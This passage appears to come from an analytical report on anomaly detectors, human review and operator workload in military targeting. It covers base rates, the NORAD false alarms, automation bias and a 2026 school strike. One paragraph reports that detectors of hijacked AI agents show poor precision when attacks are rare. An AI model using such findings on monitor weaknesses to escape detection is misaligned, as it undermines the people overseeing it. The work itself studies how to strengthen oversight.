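Even if no enemy has learned to evade the anomaly detector in the running example, about 21 of every 22 alarms will be false. The detector flags 95% of manipulated inputs and only 2% of normal ones, but there are 999 normal inputs for every manipulated one.

### Bayes' theorem applied to alarms

Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detection rate D, the false-alarm rate F, and the share of all inputs that are manipulated, π. Bayes' theorem gives

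precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

The numerator is the share of inputs that are both manipulated and flagged, and the denominator is the share flagged for any reason. Each day, the detector flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 manipulated inputs and 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 normal ones. Precision is therefore 9.5/209.3, or about 4.5%.

The same theorem can be written with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × D/F

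Here D/F is 47.5, so an alarm raises the odds of manipulation from 1:999 to about 1:21. The alarm is strong evidence, but manipulation remains unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

Catching every manipulated input would raise precision only to 4.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only 9.5 normal inputs a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A stricter threshold could achieve that rate, but the detector would also miss more attacks.

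| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Missed attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 0.5 |
| 73% | 0.1% | 7.3 | 10 | 42% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 5 |

The second row would require a better detector. The third row shows the existing detector with a stricter threshold, if its scores followed the bell curves assumed earlier. In the last row, reviewers have only 15 alarms a day to check, but half of the attacks raise no alarm.

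The detector can still be useful despite its low precision. Reviewers could find an average of 9.5 of the 10 manipulated detections by checking the 209 flagged ones, about 2% of the day's total. Only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged detections is manipulated.

### Axelsson's argument from computer security

People who overlook how rare an event is when they interpret a test commit the base-rate fallacy. The best-known account of this problem in security comes from Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His argument has five steps:

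1. A small installation with a few dozen computers records about 1,000,000 log entries a day.
2. Attackers attempt about two intrusions a day, and each affects about 10 entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions.
3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and will stop trusting them if half are false.
4. By Bayes' theorem, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it catches 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%.
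5. The anomaly detectors with published results had false-alarm rates at least ten times as high.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. In his example, even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

The fifth step has held up fairly well. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands. On live data from many clients, it produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate.

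The third step is the weakest. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. He also acknowledged that his base rates were subjective and that the choice of unit matters. In the running example, if the anomaly detector scored every frame instead of every tracked object, it would have more than a thousand chances a minute to raise a false alarm on the same truck.

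### Ways around the low starting odds

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. In the running example, a second alarm on the same object would raise the odds of manipulation from 1:21 to about 2.3:1, a probability of 69%, but only if it were independent of the first, which is difficult to achieve.

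The starting odds also vary from place to place. Suppose there is intelligence that a unit using adversarial patches is near a certain road. Suppose also that 5 of the day's 10 manipulated inputs are among 200 detections there. Then 55% of alarms on that road would be correct, compared with only 2.4% elsewhere. Reviewers could sensibly check the road's alarms first, although the unit may have moved since it was reported.

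Some false alarms do little harm. If the system responds to an alarm by switching to a thermal camera for two seconds, 200 false alarms a day may not matter. Low precision can be acceptable even when a person has to check each alarm. Reviewers check about 22 alarms for each manipulated input they find, so the reviews are worthwhile if the benefit of finding one outweighs the effort of checking 22 alarms. This calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful after hundreds of false alarms, which Axelsson doubted.

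These objections weaken the claim that a low-precision detector is impractical. The arithmetic does not change, and a commander applying it still needs some estimate of how common attacks are.

### Why the true rate is unknown

Reviewers normally see only flagged cases, so they can count the correct alarms but not the attacks that raised no alarm. Nobody can calculate the detection rate without knowing how many attacks the data contain, a problem that *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) calls a "tragedy of metrics."

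Suppose reviewers confirm that 9 of the day's alarms were manipulated inputs. The detector may have caught 90% of 10 such inputs or 10% of 90, and the alarms would look much the same either way. Checking 100 random unflagged detections a day would help distinguish the two cases. With 81 missed attacks a day, reviewers would probably find one within two days, whereas with one missed attack a day, finding one would take more than three months on average. Random checks can therefore expose a bad detector quickly, provided that reviewers recognize manipulation, though a good decoy might fool them too.

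The attack rate also changes when the enemy changes tactics. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns that adversaries can alter the ratio of attacks to normal cases over time, so a system that cannot adapt performs worse. An army might attempt no manipulation for a month and then paint hundreds of vehicles before an offensive. The table shows how precision would change with the attack rate if the detector kept its 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate.

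| Manipulated inputs among 10,000 | Alarm precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

The last row resembles a typical laboratory test, in which half of the inputs are attacks. A developer could truthfully report 98% precision from such a test, even though more than 95% of the same detector's alarms would be false in the running example.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms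 for each true one.

Changing only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to classify also moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Camouflage nets and muddy vehicles would probably have a similar effect on a surveillance network.

AUROC does not reflect the drop in precision when attacks are rare. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022), it stayed about the same when the mix varied from one normal input per attack to ten. Arp and colleagues give an artificial example with a ratio of 1 to 100, in which the receiver operating characteristic curve looks excellent although precision is low. They recommend choosing measures that suit the application. For a referral system, those measures should include precision at several plausible attack rates.

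A test can also understate the false-alarm rate. Axelsson noticed that in a DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply on new attacks while false-alarm rates hardly changed. He suspected this was because the testers had introduced new attacks but no new kinds of normal traffic. A military test could have the same flaw if it introduced new adversarial patches but kept the weather the same.

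### The false missile warnings at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Its warning system had an extreme base-rate problem in 1979 and 1980, even though it did not use neural networks. There were no real attacks, so every warning of one was false, however good the sensors were.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of response. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to evaluate unusual data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

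Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's own counts.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
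| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and only six threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists three threat assessment conferences for 1980 because it includes an incident on June 6. Most of the lower-level alerts came from something real that the sensors had detected, such as a missile test or another source of heat, rather than from equipment errors. Marsh attributes the rising numbers to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling conferences.

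The most serious false warnings came from inside NORAD's computers. On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was underway, according to a posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) relays an account in which national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

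On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in a communications computer began replacing zeros with twos in messages about the number of incoming missiles. Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the satellites and radars showed nothing. The numbers also differed between command posts and followed no logical pattern. The fault recurred on June 6, and the crews started their engines again.

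Officials disagreed about how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people recognized the errors and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the result could have been worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bayes' theorem supports his concern. A real attack is more likely in a crisis, so officers have good reason to take the same display more seriously, even when a broken chip produced it.

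The incidents also show why testing an anomaly detector on its own is not enough. A 2% false-alarm rate measured on stored images would not include alarms caused by a faulty link or by test images that leaked into the live video.

### Two detectors in series

NORAD's main protection was to compare two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected a missile's hot exhaust, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Marsh estimated how often both would falsely report the same attack for long enough to cause a retaliatory launch. She took a rate of one serious false alarm a year and assumed that these alarms arrive at random and independently. For intercontinental missiles, which fly for about 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave 3 minutes for a launch. The chance of that is

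27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.005%

so she expected to wait at least 19,467 years for such a coincidence.

That figure depends almost entirely on the sensors' false alarms being independent. Two sensors that work on different physical principles can still give the same false alarm if their data pass through the same computer. One faulty component caused the false warnings of May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980, the last while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. The comparison worked in June because officers could also see data that had not passed through that component.

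The same applies to anomaly detectors. Suppose the surveillance network adds a second detector, also with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and refers a case only if both detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 9 manipulated inputs and 4 normal ones a day. The next table shows the results if the second detector repeats more of the first one's false alarms but still confirms 95% of its true ones.

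| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms a day | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 4 | 69% |
| 10% | 20 | 31% |
| 25% | 50 | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 200 | 4% |

Two detectors trained on the same images, like the members of an ensemble, will probably share many mistakes, so a second detector would help more if it used a thermal camera or radar.

Requiring two alarms also makes evasion easier, because an attacker who gets past either detector prevents the referral. If an alarm from either detector were enough, the attacker would have to evade both. But with independent errors, that rule would produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single detector, about 396 a day, and lower precision to 2.5%.

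## What a human reviewer adds to a flagged case

A person who checks alarms acts as a second detector in series with the first. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the manipulated inputs referred to them and wrongly confirm 5% of the normal ones. In the running example, they would reduce 209 daily alarms to about 19 confirmed cases, and 46% of those would be correct, compared with 4.5% of the original alarms.

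Every handoff to a person rests on four premises: that the reviewer has information the machine lacks or has misread, enough time, enough skill, and the willingness to overrule the machine. Small weaknesses in each add up quickly. Suppose the anomaly detector flags 95% of manipulated inputs. Reviewers open 90% of those cases in time, have enough information to settle 80% of the ones they open, interpret 90% of those correctly, and act against the machine's label in 90% of those. Then

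0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.55

and the system corrects only five or six of the day's 10 manipulated inputs.

### What a person can see that the model cannot

Adversarial patches seldom fool people. If the perception model labels a launcher "truck" because of a pattern on its roof, a reviewer can catch the error by recognizing the launcher, without noticing the pattern. This is possible even when the drone is too far away for anyone to make out the pattern, as long as the vehicle's shape is clear.

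A reviewer cannot help if the system never refers the case, as can happen when a patch hides the vehicle from it completely. Masking can also limit what the reviewer sees. If the software has covered the suspicious area with a gray rectangle, only half of a launcher may be visible.

A good decoy is harder for a person to recognize because its builders usually want to fool people as well as software. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of real launchers and 90% of good plywood ones as real. If the object is equally likely to be either, their approval raises the probability that it is real only from 50% to 51%. But a commander who reads "confirmed by analyst" may treat that approval as a second, independent confirmation.

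Out-of-date information can mislead both the perception model and the reviewer without any enemy involvement. An old satellite image of a military base looks normal even if the site has since become something else. The reviewer needs a newer image, or at least the date of the old one.

### Time to understand the situation

People who have only been watching an automated system usually need time to work out what is happening before they can take over. Suppose a reviewer takes 45 seconds to handle an alarm: 5 to open it, 20 to work out where the drone is and what it has been following, 15 to examine the launcher and 5 to enter a decision. An analyst who had already been following the drone could skip most of the 20 seconds, and a short clip of what happened before the alarm might save a newcomer some of that time.

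A person reviewing a flagged case needs more than the five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group plausibly argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to think can end up approving the system's output without evaluating it. Five seconds is enough to reject something obviously wrong, but investigating something doubtful takes longer.

Patriot air-defense batteries killed three allied aviators in 2003. Two were the crew of the British Tornado mentioned earlier, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The third piloted a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down less than two weeks later, after the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. A Patriot crew works from symbols on a screen and normally can't see the aircraft, so more time would have helped mainly if the crews had used it to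 consult a separate source, such as another radar or the headquarters that tracked friendly flights.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second trial tested planning rather than image recognition, but its results are relevant to anyone who checks a machine's output. Six industry teams and one Air Force team wrote software to match aircraft and weapons to targets, and human-only crews competed against crews that used the software. Major General Robert Claude said the software generated 10 options in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the software's time as 10 seconds.

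Some of the software's options were unworkable, such as those that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, and Claude concluded that a human would have to check the results "for the foreseeable future." He did not say how many options failed or how long the checks took, but both figures matter as much as the eight seconds. If each check takes one minute, checking all 10 options takes 10 minutes, and the apparent 120-fold gain in speed falls to 1.6-fold. At two minutes each, the checks would take longer than the human crew needed to write its own three plans. A crew could stop at the first workable option, but it would lose much of the benefit of having 10.

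The cloud error was easy to find because the crew could look up the weather. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, favors starting with narrow uses of AI for a similar reason. Operators then have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, he said at a conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A reviewer's intuition comes from practice, which a referral system can reduce. In the running example, reviewers see about 2% of all detections, mostly the strange ones. They may slowly lose their sense of what an ordinary launcher looks like from the air, and they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Regular sessions on unflagged footage, including some with known answers, would help maintain their skill but take up reviewing time.

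### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or reject it even when it is good (algorithm aversion). The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew the most. Because the experiment compared different people, it doesn't prove that training changes anyone's behavior, but it is a reason to test whether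 a brief introduction to AI makes reviewers too trusting.

Military personnel may be less prone to automation bias than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less susceptible to the bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It attributes part of the potential for improvement to training in AI and in decision-making generally.

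This finding conflicts with the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that automation bias and short deadlines "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It does not refute the claim, because an individual in an experiment has no commander waiting for an answer and no queue of other targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* itself warns that decisions higher up may bring flawed systems into use even if no individual operator shows automation bias, and it suggests experiments with teams.

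The share of labels that reviewers accept does not reveal whether they are biased, since accepting 95% of labels is reasonable if 95% are right. A better test shows reviewers similar images with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Suppose they identify the object correctly 90% of the time with no label, 95% with a correct label and 70% with a wrong one. If the machine is right on a share m of the cases, reviewers who see its labels will be right on

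0.95m + 0.70(1 − m)

of them. This exceeds 90% only if m is above 80%. A perception model may easily reach that on ordinary detections and fall well short on the ones that it refers. Showing the label could therefore help reviewers on average across all detections but make them worse on flagged cases.

### False alarms and rare attacks

People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to a warning system that is usually wrong, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In the running example, about 21 of every 22 alarms are false, so a reviewer who dismissed all of them without looking would be right 95% of the time. A manager who judged reviewers by overall accuracy might reward that reviewer.

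The harm from skipped alarms is easy to underestimate because the anomaly detector's statistics do not change. If reviewers skip half of the alarms at random, the detector still flags 95% of manipulated inputs, but reviewers properly examine at most 47.5% of them. Grouping alarms can reduce the temptation to skip them. If a snowfall causes 80 alarms on one road, a reviewer could examine a sample and handle the rest as a group, although an enemy could hide a painted launcher among the unexamined cases.

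A reviewer can also look at an image and miss what is there. In visual search, people tend to find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. This problem differs from the cry-wolf effect and can persist even if reviewers are conscientious. It is probably most serious when reviewers spot-check unflagged detections, because in the running example only about 1 in 20,000 of those is manipulated.

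Airport security services deal with this partly by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. A surveillance network could do the same with known manipulated images. Adding 20 a day to the 209 alarms would increase the work by about 10% and raise the share of manipulated cases from 4.5% to 13%. It would also measure how often reviewers miss manipulated images. After 30 days they would have seen 600 test images, enough to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within about 2.4 percentage points.

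The test images have to resemble what the enemy does, or reviewers will become good at finding only the test images. They also have to stay out of the live targeting data. In 1979, NORAD had a false alarm because a simulated attack got into its live warning system.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of what is known about the review before the strike comes from unnamed officials.

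The known error was in the target data, not in a perception model's reading of a manipulated image. US military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Guard base in one compound, but in images from 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

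Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a Chinese summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, likewise lists the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

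Several checks could have exposed the error:

- Intelligence officers are expected to verify older target data against newer imagery, according to a New York Times report republished in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.
- Human reviewers would normally have looked over the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they saw anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone did.
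- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, according to EconoTimes' account of a Bloomberg investigation, which linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. But the target-development software did contain alerts. Sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

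If that account is accurate, the warnings worked but the people who received them did not act on them. Correct alerts about old data are especially easy to dismiss as false alarms, because most military bases are still bases ten years later. The sources blamed haste, though, so the case is not direct evidence of the cry-wolf effect.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but by September, according to 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some US Central Command staff had expected Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. These accounts are compatible, because a person can make the final decision while wrongly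 assuming that the software has already checked the facts.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag anomalies and inconsistencies to analysts, but it cannot correct the official databases itself. More flags may help reviewers who would otherwise have seen nothing wrong, but they will do little when commanders are in a hurry unless someone has to resolve each flag before the strike can proceed.

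### What the reviewer's screen should show

Suppose the system refers the launcher beside the road with the message "Anomaly score 0.87." The reviewer learns that something is unusual but not what to check. A more useful message might be:

> The roof has an unusual texture in 28 of 30 frames. The object is estimated to be 55% likely to be a launcher and 40% likely to be a crane truck. The image was taken 20 seconds ago. There are 90 seconds left to decide. If no one decides, the drone keeps watching and does not fire.

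The reason shown with a flag should describe what the anomaly detector measured. "Unusual texture on the roof" shows the reviewer where to look, whereas "adversarial attack" states a cause the detector usually can't establish. Even an accurate reason can narrow the reviewer's attention. Someone told to inspect the roof may not notice that the wheels are made of plywood, so the screen should make it easy to examine the rest of the vehicle.

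Reviewers need the raw image at full resolution, without masking or smoothing. Ideally they would see it and enter a quick judgment before seeing the perception model's label. The system could then show the label and prompt for a final decision if the two differ. This takes a few extra seconds, but it preserves an independent opinion and records how often reviewers change their judgment after seeing the label. For a fixed site, the screen should also show the newest available image beside the one the target record is based on, with both dates.

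Showing alternative labels reminds the reviewer that "launcher" is one of several possibilities. But if the object is something new, the percentages shown with the labels may be meaningless, so the list should also include "none of these" and "cannot tell." Without "cannot tell," a reviewer looking at a blurred image has to guess, and the system will record the guess as a human confirmation.

A countdown may push reviewers to answer too quickly, but without one they can't judge whether there is time for another drone pass or a call to a nearby unit. It should appear with the fallback action, meaning what the system will do if nobody decides. A reviewer who knows that the drone will keep watching can use all 90 seconds. If the system would instead fire when time runs out, the reviewer needs to know that immediately.

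These recommendations are based on how reviews fail, but a particular screen could still make reviews worse. Developers can test a new screen on recorded cases with known answers by comparing reviewers who use it with reviewers who use the old one. The most informative cases are those the machine labeled incorrectly, because a screen that merely leads reviewers to agree with the machine will look good on all the others.

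## How many platforms and referrals one operator can handle

A well-designed screen helps only if someone opens the case in time. Whether they do depends on how many drones or other platforms each operator supervises and how many alarms reviewers have to check.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of platforms that one person can supervise. The basic formula is

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a platform can perform acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it back on track. Fan-out, the number of platforms one operator can handle, is NT/IT + 1. If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The operator attends to the other five drones during the 10 minutes and returns to the first just as it needs help.

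Six drones that each need 2 minutes in every 12 keep the operator busy 100% of the time, so this works only if they take turns perfectly. In practice, two drones will sometimes need help at once, or the operator will not notice that one of them does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

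With 2 minutes of waiting per interaction, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (10/4 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

An anomaly detector can lower fan-out further, because each alarm the operator has to handle shortens the neglect time. If alarms reduced neglect time from 10 minutes to 5, fan-out would be 5/4 + 1 = 2.25.

### One operator with four drones

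Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones sent to attack air defenses. The participants changed routes when plans went wrong and, in most versions, told the drones when to arm and fire. The software recorded three kinds of delay:

- Once an operator had selected a drone with a problem, solving the problem took 82 seconds on average.
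- A drone that had to wait while the operator finished with another one waited 35 seconds on average.
- When a drone needed help and the operator did not realize it, the average delay was 264 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which software aid the operators had. The reduction was smallest with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

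One aid, which warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, seems to have backfired. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked current problems, and longer queues formed. Only three people used each aid, so this may not hold in general, but it is a reason to test any display that forecasts a reviewer's workload before adding it.

### Referrals as a queue

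The anomaly detector in the running example raises about 209 alarms a day. Some reviews take 45 seconds, while others require a newer image or a call to a nearby unit. Suppose the average is 4 minutes. The alarms then require about 837 minutes of work a day, which is 58% of the time available in one continuously staffed seat. This percentage is the referral load. Staffing the seat for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people.

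If alarms arrive at random, the average wait before a reviewer opens a case is

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2

S is the average review time, ρ is the referral load, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by S. If v is 1, as it might be with many short reviews and a few long ones, the wait is 4 × 0.58/0.42, or about 5.5 minutes. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, v would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

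The reviewer is idle 42% of the time, yet about half of the cases are unopened after 90 seconds. One reviewer may therefore be enough for surveillance, but not for decisions needed within a minute or two.

| Alarms a day | Referral load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | 58% | 5.5 minutes |
| 252 | 70% | 9 minutes |
| 300 | 83% | 20 minutes |
| 342 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 356 | 99% | 6 hours |

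Waits grow so fast because they depend on the reviewer's spare time. Raising the load from 95% to 99% adds only 14 alarms a day but cuts spare time from 5% to about 1%. The waits are long-run averages, and the 6-hour wait would take weeks or months to build up.

A small change in the false-alarm rate can therefore overwhelm a reviewer. In the earlier example with camouflage nets, the rate rose from 2% to 2.9%, which would mean about 300 alarms a day and nearly four times the wait. At 3.5%, one seat has almost no spare time, and above that the backlog keeps growing.

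Reviewers' performance may suffer well before that point. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the reviewer in the example would have only 12% of the day left for other work. A drone that needs 2 minutes in every 12 takes up 17% of an operator's time, so this reviewer should not also supervise even one drone.

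### Bursts, shift changes and jammed links

Alarms rarely arrive at random, because one cause often triggers many of them. Suppose a snowfall adds 80 alarms in a few minutes, which take more than 5 hours of work to review. Ordinary alarms keep arriving, so the reviewer can spend only 42% of their time on the backlog, and clearing it would take nearly 13 hours. An enemy can also cause such bursts on purpose.

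Sudden increases may also make people less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to report its color. Adding 2 or 4 drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding 8 lowered it. After small decreases, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the number stayed the same. Noticing a missing drone is very different from judging whether an unclear object is a launcher, so this is only weak evidence about reviewers.

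A 15-minute shift change delays about two new alarms, which is a minor problem. Lost context may matter more. The outgoing reviewer may know that wet snow has been causing the strange textures on one road, while the incoming reviewer has to work that out from scratch. Overlapping shifts would help, but they require more staff time.

When jamming cuts the link to the drones, alarms accumulate on board and arrive together once the link returns. An hour without a link would delay about 9 alarms, or 35 minutes of work, and the reviewer would need about 83 minutes to catch up, by which time a mobile launcher may have left. Some units avoid jamming by using drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

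### DARPA's swarm trials

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program ran the largest public test of one person supervising many robots. One team built a system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Another team aimed to have one operator command more than 150, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

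Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured workload in the first team's final exercise, at a mock town on a US Army base in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and assigned tactics, such as surveying a building, to groups of drones and ground robots, which planned their own routes.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3%, as overload. This rose to 16% during the busiest 35 minutes, when the team launched as many vehicles as it could in front of visitors. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came later in the same shift, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active.

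The trial by Adams and colleagues shows that one trained person can direct about 100 vehicles when software handles the driving. But it had only two commanders, both on the project team since 2017, and other people changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset prevented eye tracking, so the researchers estimated visual workload using average values from a model, which would not have shown a sudden increase in visual demands.

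The trial also provides little evidence about referrals, because the robots had almost nothing ambiguous to identify. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and the software looked up each tag's number in a table. If a tenth of the tags had been unreadable and the commander had needed to judge them from video, the workload could have been much higher.

Technical failures were demanding even when few vehicles were moving. During one windy shift, the radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and the team had to restart every vehicle each time it restarted the network. The commander's workload that day averaged 50.3 on a 100-point scale, almost the same as the 50.5 on the visitors' day. An operator's limit should therefore allow for days when vehicles need help more often.

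### Operator ratios in Ukraine and the United States

In combat, the numbers are smaller. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian swarms coordinate three, eight or as many as 25 drones. With one of these systems, the operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones divide the work and adjust to losses. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has one pilot run a raid by five bombers because it is short of people.

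The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a method that reduces waiting. Cargo drones take off one after another and fly autonomously toward the destination, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the method with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, but does not say how many drones each operator handles.

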